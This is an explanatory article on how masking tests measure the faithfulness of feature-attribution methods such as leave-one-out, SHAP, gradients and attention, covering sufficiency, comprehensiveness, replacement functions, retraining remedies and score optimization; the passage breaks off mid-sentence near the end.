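# Comparing feature-attribution methods by faithfulness: leave-one-out, SHAP, expected gradients, gradient saliency and attention under input masking

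## How masking tests whether an attribution is faithful

A feature-attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts are called features, and the list of scores is the attribution. In text, a feature is usually a token, which is a word or part of one. In images, it may be a square patch of pixels or, for models that answer questions about pictures, the vector of numbers an object detector uses to describe one object. People use attributions to look for errors and biases in a model and to decide how much to rely on a particular output. Many methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction.

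When a classifier labels the film review line "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, an attribution for that prediction gives each of the line's nine words a score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four attribution methods to this sentence and one trained network, and the methods produced different scores. The correct attribution is normally unknown, so we can't choose between the methods by comparing their scores with it.

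Very simple models have a correct attribution. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄. When all four inputs equal 1, their contributions are clearly 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. A neural network combines its inputs through many nonlinear steps, so it has no such list of coefficients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers assess attributions through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Masking is the most common of these proxies.

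### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

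The distinction rules out asking people to grade explanations, which would be the easiest substitute for the missing ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Labels of the right answer do not help either, because an attribution should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions also does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust predictions with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model processed the text. They worry most about a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes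 a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons.

An attribution method can agree with human judgment better than another method does and still be less faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, the attention weights of a BERT-based classifier agreed with the human marks better than LIME did, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. Agreement was 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, on a scale where random scores reached 0.259. Yet removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did better than attention on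 both measures.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) analyzed four million predictions by models that answer questions about computer-generated scenes. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90 percent of the time when the explanation matched human judgment best, and about 12.5 percent of the time when it matched worst. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement with human judgment had essentially no relationship with correctness. The paper acknowledges that these are correlations, but they suggest that agreement with people is informative about a model only after something else has established that the explanation is faithful.

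Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, and a masking test gives a score of this kind.

### Masks, replacements and v(S)

An experiment can test whether an attribution is faithful. If the classifier relied on "amazingly", removing the word should lower its confidence that the review is positive.

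A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry per feature, where one means "keep" and zero means "hide". Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so a replacement function specifies what stands in for each hidden one. For text, common choices are to delete the token, swap it for a special mask token or set its vector to zero. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on answering questions about pictures, each generated scene had 15 detected objects, and they hid an object by setting every entry of its vector to negative one.

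Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the rule for replacing masked features is part of what "important" means. A feature matters to a prediction only compared with an input where it is absent, and the replacement rule defines that input. Two rules can therefore give different but equally legitimate answers. Replacement rules can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the model's training data.

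Given a replacement function, the value function v(S) is the model's output for the explained class when only the features in the set S are kept. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(none) is the output when every feature is hidden. A model with three features has eight such values, and one with fifteen has 32,768. Nobody computes them all for realistic inputs, so every masking method or test uses only some of them.

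A three-feature model is small enough to write out in full:

f = 0.1 + 0.6·min(1, a + b) + 0.2·c

Here a, b and c equal 1 when features A, B and C are kept and 0 when they are hidden. For example, A and B could be two strong words of praise in a review, either of which is enough for the classifier to label the review positive, and C could be a milder compliment.

| Features kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
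| none | 0.1 |
| A | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

C adds 0.2 in every combination. A adds 0.6 when B is hidden and nothing when B is present, and the same is true of B with respect to A. This violates what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Scoring features one by one relies on this assumption. A single number can fully describe C's contribution but not A's, even when the complete table is known. An attribution method therefore has to choose a compromise between 0 and 0.6 for A, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they choose it.

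### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two scores that most later comparisons use. Let T be the set of features that an attribution ranks highest. Then:

sufficiency = v(N) − v(T)

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without T)

Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better, since a good selection should be enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when those features are masked and the rest remain. Higher is better, since little evidence should remain once a good selection is masked. A selection can do much better on one measure than on the other. In the three-feature model, the set containing only A has a sufficiency of 0.2 but a comprehensiveness of 0, because B makes up for the loss of A.

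An attribution is a ranking, and the formulas need a set, so someone has to choose a cut-off. ERASER's first solution was to keep as many tokens as people had marked on average in that dataset. Its second, which became standard, was to average over several cut-offs. Writing T(q) for the top q percent of features and m for the number of cut-offs:

sufficiency = (1/m) · Σ [v(N) − v(T(q))]

comprehensiveness = (1/m) · Σ [v(N) − v(N without T(q))]

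The sums run over the chosen values of q. ERASER used 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, Hase and colleagues dropped the 1 percent level, and Ying and colleagues used 10, 25 and 50 percent. These choices matter on short inputs because different levels can keep the same words. Hase and colleagues round the number of kept tokens up, so for the nine-word review the 5 and 10 percent levels both keep the same single word, which then accounts for half of the sufficiency score. A smaller difference is that ERASER's formula includes a zeroth step and divides by six, whereas Chan and colleagues leave out that step and divide by five. In comprehensiveness the zeroth step hides no tokens and adds zero to the sum, so Chan and colleagues' score is a fifth higher for the same ranking. These differences don't affect comparisons of methods within one study, but they are a reason not to compare raw scores across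 papers.

Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident in its prediction given only the top-ranked features than given the whole input. This usually suggests that the hidden part contained evidence against the predicted class. It cannot happen in the three-feature model, because no feature lowers the output. If we add a feature D that subtracts 0.1, the full input scores 0.8 while A and C alone score 0.9, so sufficiency is −0.1. Lower is better, so negative values count as good, but they need to be compared with the scores of random rankings. On ERASER's dataset of medical trial reports, a gradient-based ranking reached −0.138, but random rankings averaged −0.026, so just shortening those documents made the model slightly more confident. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when confidence rises after the supposedly important features are removed, and that counts against the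 attribution.

A researcher must also choose which class to explain, because a classifier gives a probability to every class and v(S) tracks only one of them. The choice matters when the prediction is wrong. An attribution for the predicted class then describes why the model made its mistake, while an attribution for the true class describes what supported the answer it rejected. The two faithfulness scores track the predicted class, but a researcher can compute the attribution for either. Ying and colleagues tried both on a model that answered roughly seven in ten questions correctly. Leave-one-out, which hides one feature at a time, did better when it explained the predicted answer, with a sufficiency of −5.0 percentage points compared with 2.6 for the true answer. Most methods showed the same tendency, as one would expect from a test that measures confidence in the predicted answer, though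 plain gradients did better with the true answer on that dataset.

### The perturbation curve

Both scores descend from a test for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The procedure disturbs image regions one after another, starting with the region that the attribution ranks highest, and records the class score after every step. Plotted against the number of disturbed regions, the results form a perturbation curve, or deletion curve. A good ranking makes it fall early. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) turns the plot into one number: the average drop from the original output,

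AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · Σ [v(N) − v(N without the top k features)]

with k running from 0 to L, the number of steps. Where the replacement content is random, each term is itself an average over several draws, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) spells out. In the three-feature model every full curve starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1, so a ranking can only change how soon the fall comes.

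The 2015 procedure also runs in reverse, disturbing the least relevant regions first, and the curve should then stay high for as long as possible. Hiding the lowest-ranked features means keeping the highest-ranked ones, so the drop along this second curve is a form of sufficiency. Edin and colleagues define comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way, averaging over every possible step instead of a few cut-offs. With these definitions, the area between the two curves equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Papers use "AOPC" for both the full curve and ERASER's five-level average.

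### How much the scores can settle

There is no ground truth for attributions, and so none for the tests either, but the tests can be tried on attributions that are almost certainly bad. Chan and colleagues paired the output of an established method with random scores for the same input, 8,000 times for each combination of dataset and model, and counted how often a test scored the established method higher. For a BERT classifier, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7 percent of pairs and sufficiency in 73.6 percent, averaged over three datasets. Another test, which measures the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes, did so in 67.6 percent. This test can also contradict sufficiency. On the cop-story review, it ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last, while sufficiency did the reverse.

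The experiment assumes that established methods beat random scoring, which is plausible on average but not guaranteed for every input. The test favored random scoring in about one in four pairs, and some of those results may reflect poor attributions rather than a poor test. Either way, a score on a single input is weak evidence, and an average over a dataset is more reliable.

Scores from different models are harder to compare. Edin and colleagues compare the linear model above with a second one, whose weights are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With exactly correct attributions for both, the first scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness and the second 0.90, because the second depends mostly on one feature. Among real classifiers tested on the same short reviews, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for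 the second. Edin and colleagues then rescaled each score by the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and input. This often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, which had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the original ranking across five datasets of longer texts. The two scores are therefore best suited to comparing several methods on one model, with a random ranking for reference. Sun finds them still in common use in 2026 and recommends reading them as specific diagnostic tests, since masking can also remove useful context and tests only one kind of dependence between features and prediction.

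### The methods under comparison

Leave-one-out scores a feature by how much the output changes when only that feature is hidden, while keep-one-in uses the output when only that feature is kept. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs to estimate each feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all orders in which features can be added. Average effect also samples random masks, but takes the mean difference between outputs with and without the feature. Gradient saliency, or vanilla gradient, uses the slope of the output with respect to the feature, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in it. Expected gradients takes this slope at random points between the input and sampled baseline inputs, which stand for "no information", multiplies each slope by the feature's difference from its baseline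 value, and averages the results. Attention scores each feature by its attention weight, a number that some models compute internally to control how much of the feature's information they pass on.

Leave-one-out, keep-one-in, Kernel SHAP and average effect all compute v(S), which the faithfulness scores also measure. Edin and colleagues report the criticism that such tests are close to being attribution methods themselves and may partly favor methods that resemble them. Gradient saliency and attention weights don't need masked inputs, so they lack that advantage.

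## Replacing a feature without confusing the model

A classifier trained on complete reviews learns nothing about blanks, so masked reviews are out-of-distribution inputs and its output on them can be erratic.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and replaced its words one at a time, most important first, with the token for an unknown word. The classifier's confidence that the phrase was positive fell from 99.1 percent to 71.7 percent after they replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". It then rose to 86.0 percent after they replaced "The", and to 94.8 percent when only "words" remained, though that word is hardly evidence of a good film. When they deleted the words instead, confidence never fell below 88.0 percent and ended at 94.6 percent.

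Crothers and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors for masked texts with the average vector for the whole dataset. The more tokens they masked, the further the vectors moved from that average, on all four datasets and for both BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure. Masking can also affect the two models' predictions very differently. On a dataset of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, they classified about equally well, but masking changed BERT's prediction at some point for 91 percent of the comments and RoBERTa's for only 14 percent. RoBERTa's stability may be desirable here, since about nine in ten comments were harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

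### Lost information or distribution shift

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that unfamiliar inputs make masking tests ambiguous. If a classifier does worse on masked inputs, it may have lost information it needs, or it may be unable to handle inputs of that kind. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 76.68 percent of unaltered test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant color, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks of the same design, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, but the original network could not use it.

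Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color. Do this separately for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set, and average over five such networks.

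Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should greatly reduce accuracy, because even a new network needs them. Neither plain gradients nor integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a black image to the input, did better than a random ranking. The two methods that clearly beat the random ranking both compute gradients on many noisy copies of the image. One then averages the squares of these gradients, and the other takes their variance. The full experiment required 540 altered datasets.

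Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking on a linear model, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, hiding those features quickly lowered accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they began hiding the informative features.

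This result is less clear-cut than it looks. Each data point has the form

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z determines the label, a is nonzero only for the four informative features, η is a random disturbance common to all 16, and ε is independent noise. A linear model that fits such data well uses the other 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, so hiding them makes its predictions worse. A model retrained without them can still predict well, because it can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR thus measures whether the hidden features carried information about the label that the remaining ones cannot replace, which can differ from how much the original model depended on them.

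Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of information is removed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct label to the new model, which can happen when the pattern of removed features reveals the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR toward blurry attributions.

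### The influence of the random seed

Hase and colleagues argue that when replacing features lowers a trained model's confidence, the replacement is unambiguously the cause of the drop. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

They also object to out-of-distribution inputs because the training data does little to determine the model's output on them. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing words with the mask token. Each input has only one word, so every masked input is just the mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. A word's importance is the output for the word minus the output for the mask token. The output for the mask token depends mostly on the model prior (the tendencies built into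 the model before it sees any data), the training settings, and the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples.

For example, two training runs might both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one run gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

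Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. People expect a feature's score to reflect what the model learned about that feature from data. The same objection applies to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics, which use the same masked inputs.

This argument depends on what people want from an explanation. A developer who only wants to know what one network does with a mask token still gets a correct answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs. But training data constrain those predictions, whereas nothing in the data constrains the response to an unfamiliar token. This seems a good reason to avoid inputs with unfamiliar tokens when someone wants to know which words the model learned to treat as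 evidence.

### Five ways to hide a word

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, a replacement function that produces less unfamiliar ones should help. Hase and colleagues compared five for text:

| Replacement function | What happens to a hidden token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in its place, but the network gives it zero attention |
| Mask token | The special mask token takes its place |
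| Deletion | It disappears, and the text becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces the vector that represents it |
| Marginalizing | A language model guesses the missing words, and the classifier's outputs are averaged over the guesses |

The attention mask and deletion both keep the hidden word from contributing, but deletion also moves the later words forward, while the mask leaves the remaining words in their original positions. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the attention mask sets the hidden token's share of attention to zero and rescales the other shares to sum to 1. Marginalizing uses BERT or RoBERTa to fill in the missing words, with ten sampled completions per text, and took more than ten times as long as the other methods.

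To compare the five replacement functions, Hase and colleagues hid 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured the classifiers' accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which contains short film reviews. Because every function hides the same share of the text, Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs are.

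The attention mask and the mask token performed best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.42 and 4.72 points. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, which is a reason for caution about using it by default, as earlier work often did. Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it is the only one of the five that produces complete sentences.

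The result for marginalizing is hard to interpret because the researchers used only one mask for it, to save time, while for the other four methods they drew ten random masks per text and took the majority prediction. Ten masks together reveal more of the text than one, so part of the gap may come from the voting. A language model's guesses can also mislead a classifier. For example, if the hidden word is "dreadful", a fluent guess might be "wonderful".

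### Training on masked inputs

Choosing a better replacement function only reduces the problem. Hase and colleagues' main remedy is counterfactual training, which makes masked inputs a normal part of the model's training data:

1. Take a batch of training examples and copy each one.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens.
3. Choose that many tokens at random and hide the rest with the replacement function that the later explanations will use.
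4. Give the copy the same label as the original, and train on the originals and copies together.

The masks are random because real attributions would take too much computation. Some methods need hundreds or thousands of model runs for one explanation, and training would require a new explanation for every example each time the model changed.

The supplement gives the accuracy of BERT on unmasked test examples under both kinds of training:

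| Dataset | Standard training (%) | Counterfactual training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

Counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. No single difference is large compared with its statistical uncertainty, but accuracy fell on five of the six datasets. However, BERT became much better at classifying masked texts from SNLI, with gains of up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement function also almost stopped mattering. The researchers used four functions in counterfactual training and left out marginalizing because it takes too much computation. The only statistically significant difference they report among the four was 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector, with 80 percent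 of the tokens hidden. They recommend counterfactual training with the attention mask, the mask token or deletion.

Counterfactual training often made the faithfulness scores worse. Hase and colleagues ran a random search that tried many sets of tokens and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 points for standard models to 31.62 for counterfactually trained ones. On SNLI, the best sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38. They argue that unfamiliar inputs easily push a standard model's confidence toward 0 or 1, so a search can find sets of words that score well for the wrong reasons. On this account, a good score on a standard model partly reflects how poorly the model handles inputs with words removed.

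Counterfactual training has to happen before anyone explains the model, so it does not help with a finished model that cannot be retrained. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that it removes all influence of the random seed. But unlike ROAR, it needs only one round of training, and the attributions and the test both apply to the model that people use.

Madsen and colleagues developed a similar procedure, masked fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch unmasked and, for every example in the other half, draw the share of hidden tokens uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. This covers the whole range, whereas Hase and colleagues' four fixed levels always hide at least half the text, and comprehensiveness mostly hides much less. Madsen and colleagues also use both masked and unmasked examples to decide when to stop training. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on average on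 unmasked text, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. Training the larger version of RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets.

They also checked whether the masked inputs had become familiar to the model. A text with every token masked reveals only its length, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models fell below this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it. A second check compared the network's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation data. The test inputs were masked according to each attribution method, because these methods don't choose tokens at random. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100 percent masking. This kind of test can detect unfamiliar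 inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

Masked fine-tuning does not carry over directly to causal language models, which generate text from left to right and include most chatbots. It builds on the limited use of mask tokens in the original training of models such as RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues suggest preparing causal models in a similar way, by masking random tokens during additional training. They also suggest telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some text may be redacted, and marking the gaps accordingly. They tested neither idea in that work. The second requires no retraining, but it would need the same checks, because a model that can interpret the instruction correctly may still respond erratically to the gaps.

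### Hiding part of an image

The same problem is easier to see in images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its predictions had little to do with the original content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

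A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a complete grid of pixels, so any removed pixels have to be replaced with other values. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and treats each one as a token with its own position, so a researcher can leave some patches out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For text, deletion was not among the best methods in Hase and colleagues' test of standard models. One difference is that the remaining image patches keep their positions, as words do under an attention mask, whereas deleting a word shifts the positions of the words after it.

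The bias can make a masking test useless. Jain and colleagues scored image patches with LIME, then hid the highest-ranked ones to see how quickly the prediction changed. They tested ResNet-50 with four attributions: its own, one from a copy trained with a different seed, one from the vision transformer, and a random one. The predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. When they used a ResNet-50 trained with half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions changed fastest with its own attribution. The same was true of the transformer, even without such training.

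More realistic replacements reduce the bias but can restore information that the mask was supposed to hide. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, hid random patches and recorded how much confidence the model kept in its original prediction. The model kept the most confidence when a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, filled the gaps. They treat high remaining confidence as a sign of reliable inputs, but it could also mean that the diffusion model has restored some of the hidden content, since a good image generator will draw the rest of a dog if most of it is visible.

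Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the two properties separately and found that replacements removing more information produced images less like those the model was trained on. This trade-off remained when they filled the gaps with an image-generating model. They propose designing a replacement image for each model so that the features in the model's second-to-last layer are close to zero, which improved the balance in their tests.

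### When the method and the test hide features differently

When the faithfulness test uses a different replacement function from the masking method it evaluates, such as Kernel SHAP, the two are based on different value functions v(S). An attribution can then describe the method's v(S) correctly and still score poorly on the test.

Picard and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. If the test replaces feature i with zero, the output changes by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking orders features by this product. Hiding features one at a time with zeros gives that ranking, as does multiplying the gradient by the input. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value. Gradient saliency, which equals wᵢ, is then optimal. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 0.1, and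 another has weight 1 and value 1. The second feature matters more under the first test (1 against 0.3), but the first matters more under the second test (1.5 against 0.5).

For real networks, the effect is large enough to change which method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues ran the perturbation-curve test, which they call pixel flipping, with 40 combinations of replacement function, number of patches and image classifier. Replacing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and replacing the least important first gave 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first when patches from random training images replaced the removed ones and last when a diffusion model filled them in. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a particular method could choose the setup in which it does best.

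They recommend scoring the area between the two curves, one for each order of removal. This reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly about methods near the bottom. Picard and colleagues later tested the same score with more attribution methods and replacements, and found that some instability remained. They also warn that stable rankings don't necessarily mean the test is good. Rankings changed less when they started from a fully replaced image and restored the most important pixels first, but 80 percent of that score came from images very different from the images the model was trained on. Sufficiency is exposed to the same problem because it also keeps only the top-ranked features.

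Blücher and colleagues measured how much a method gains when its replacement function matches the test's. They computed Shapley values with several replacement functions and graded them with a test that filled gaps by extending the surrounding pixels. Shapley values based on the same filling scored 0.47, while those based on the dataset's average color, the worst mismatch, scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network, scored 0.35, the best result for a method that did not estimate Shapley values. Matching therefore explained only part of the advantage of Shapley values. The matching version came first in six of the eight combinations of test replacement and score, and lost by tiny margins in the other two.

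Hase and colleagues' own comparison of methods has a mismatch of this kind. Their test, LIME and the search methods all used the attention mask, but integrated gradients used a row of mask tokens as its baseline input. The counterfactually trained models had been trained with the attention mask but not with mask tokens, so the choice of baseline may explain some of integrated gradients' poor results in that comparison.

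## What the two faithfulness scores reward

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favor different rankings even when a method and its test hide features in the same way. A and B are interchangeable in the three-feature model, which leaves three different rankings to compare. The table gives each ranking's scores for its top feature, for its top two features, and on average.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness: one, two | Average | Sufficiency: one, two | Average |
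|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A, B, C | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1 |

No ranking is best on both scores. The ranking A, B, C has the best comprehensiveness, because hiding A and B together removes all the strong praise. The ranking A, C, B has the best sufficiency, because A and C are enough to restore the full output, but it has the worst comprehensiveness. A ranking scores well on comprehensiveness if it puts every copy of the same evidence near the top, and on sufficiency if it follows one copy with different evidence.

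### From one feature to several

Hiding only feature i gives a comprehensiveness of v(N) − v(N without i), which is its leave-one-out score, so the best single feature to hide is always the one with the highest leave-one-out score, here C. Keeping only feature i gives a sufficiency of v(N) − v(i). Lower sufficiency is better, so the best single feature to keep is the one with the highest keep-one-in score, v(i), here A or B.

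Neither rule carries over to larger sets. The leave-one-out scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.2, so the top two features are C and either A or B. Hiding those two lowers the output by 0.2, but hiding A and B lowers it by 0.6. The keep-one-in scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so the top two are A and B. Keeping those two gives an output of 0.7, but keeping A and C gives 0.9. You can't tell from single-feature scores that A and B duplicate each other. If every feature contributed independently, both methods would give the same ranking, and that ranking would be the best one for sets of every size.

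A ranking is also limited because its top pair must include its top feature. The best single feature to hide is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can be best at both sizes. Choosing a separate set for each size would give an average comprehensiveness of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the best ranking.

### Searching for the highest score

If a score measures the quality of an attribution, one could search directly for the attribution that maximizes it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The film reviews in their experiment had 19 words on average, and 19 words have about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, so they used beam search, which keeps only a short list of promising partial rankings:

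1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend each ranking on the list by every feature it does not yet contain.
3. Add up the score of each extended ranking over all the set sizes reached so far.
4. Keep the best B rankings, where B is the beam size, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat until the rankings are complete, then return the best one.

This works because both scores are sums, and each term depends only on which features come first. A beam that is too small can still miss the best ranking. Suppose the search maximizes comprehensiveness alone in the three-feature model. With a beam size of 1, it keeps only C after the first step, because hiding A or B alone has no effect, and ends with the ranking C, A, B. With a beam size of 2, it also keeps A or B, and then finds the large drop from hiding both.

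Zhou and Shah explained a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, deleting words to hide them and using a beam size of 100. They averaged both scores over every number of words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 |
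| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Even with a beam size of 1, the search beat LIME on both scores and took 0.38 seconds per review, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Zhou and Shah suggest that an explanation could be optimal on both scores at once, but the three-feature model shows that this is not always possible. Beating six other methods on both scores is also a weaker result than reaching the best possible value of each.

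Hase and colleagues search for a separate set of tokens for each share of the text that the test keeps, instead of ranking the tokens. Their most successful algorithm is parallel local search. A local search starts with a candidate, tries small changes, and keeps those that improve the score. Suppose the task is to hide two features in the three-feature model. If the search starts with A and C, swapping C for B raises the drop from 0.2 to 0.6. Running several searches side by side makes it less likely that all of them get stuck at a poor solution.

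On six text datasets, with the compute budget controlled, parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries many feature sets at random and keeps the best. It beat random search by up to 20.8 points, and the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. The popular methods LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat random search.

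### Whether optimizing the score is circular

If a search picks the attribution with the highest score, that score mainly shows that the search worked. Zhou and Shah discuss this objection as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The attribution might score well because of details of the formula, or because of words that change the model's output only in one odd combination.

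They reply in part that the line between methods and tests is already arbitrary. Any test defines a method, which is to search for the attribution that scores best on it, and any method defines a test, which could measure how far other attributions are from its own. Leave-one-out, for example, is optimal by construction on a published test that correlates each word's score with the drop in confidence when only that word is removed. It scored 1.000, and LIME came second with 0.527. On this view, someone who trusts a score has no reason to prefer a method that does worse on it.

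The same argument can be made against the tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Methods designed to have this property pass trivially. In the three-feature model the difference is 0.8, so an attribution that gives C 0.8 and the other two features 0 would pass, although C contributes only 0.2.

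Zhou and Shah also looked for signs of overfitting in their experiment:

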